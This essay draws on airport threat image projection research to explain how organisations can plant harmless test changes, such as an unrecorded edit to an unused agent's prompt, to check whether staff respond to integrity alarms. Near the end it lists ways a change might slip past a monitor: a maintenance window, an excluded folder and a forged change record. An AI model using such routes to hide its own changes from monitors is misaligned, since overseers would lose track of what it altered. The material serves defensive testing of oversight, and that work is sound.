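Airports plant false threats to test whether security staff still notice real ones. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The system randomly adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Officials hoped it would make screeners more careful.

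Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in baggage, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. The planted images let screeners see threats more often and give them immediate feedback. When a screener reports a threat, the system indicates whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the planted image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at noticing planted images had roughly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

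The planted images were easier to find than real items, so the scores overstated how many threats screeners would catch. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners considered about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Scores at the European airport rose during the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the tests became worse at distinguishing good screeners from very good ones.

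An organisation could test how staff respond to integrity alarms by occasionally making a harmless change without a change record, such as adding a meaningless sentence to the prompt of an unused agent. It would then measure how many of these changes staff investigated and how quickly. This would be much better evidence of alarm fatigue than a questionnaire, because it would measure what staff did.

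A precise result takes many tests. If staff investigated 14 of 20 planted changes, their true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range would be 60% to 78%. Buser and colleagues found that comparing individual screeners took at least 100 images per screener, and about 200 if the results had consequences such as compulsory training. Few security teams could plant that many alarms for each analyst, so the results would be more useful for judging the whole team.

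Planted alarms can also give people a better reason to respond. Suppose staff receive 361 alarms a year and only one is real. If the organisation adds one planted alarm a week, 53 of the 413 alarms will need a response, or about one in eight. An employee who ignores alarms is then likely to be found out within weeks, so they have more to lose by ignoring one, even though the risk from attackers is the same.

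The tests should cover the whole process, from the change itself to the response. Adding an invented alarm to an analyst's queue tests only the analyst, much as a planted image tests only how well an airport screener reads X-rays. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports continue their covert tests because these also test manual searches of bags and passengers. An organisation could make an unrecorded change during a maintenance window, put a harmless test file in an excluded folder and give the monitor a forged change record. If no alarm follows, the silencing method has hidden the change, and training the analysts would not help.

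Staff may also mistake a real attack for a test. Airport screeners can make a related mistake if they assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. An organisation could reduce this risk by keeping its list of planted changes secret until someone has finished investigating. Staff would then have to treat every alarm as real until they found the cause.
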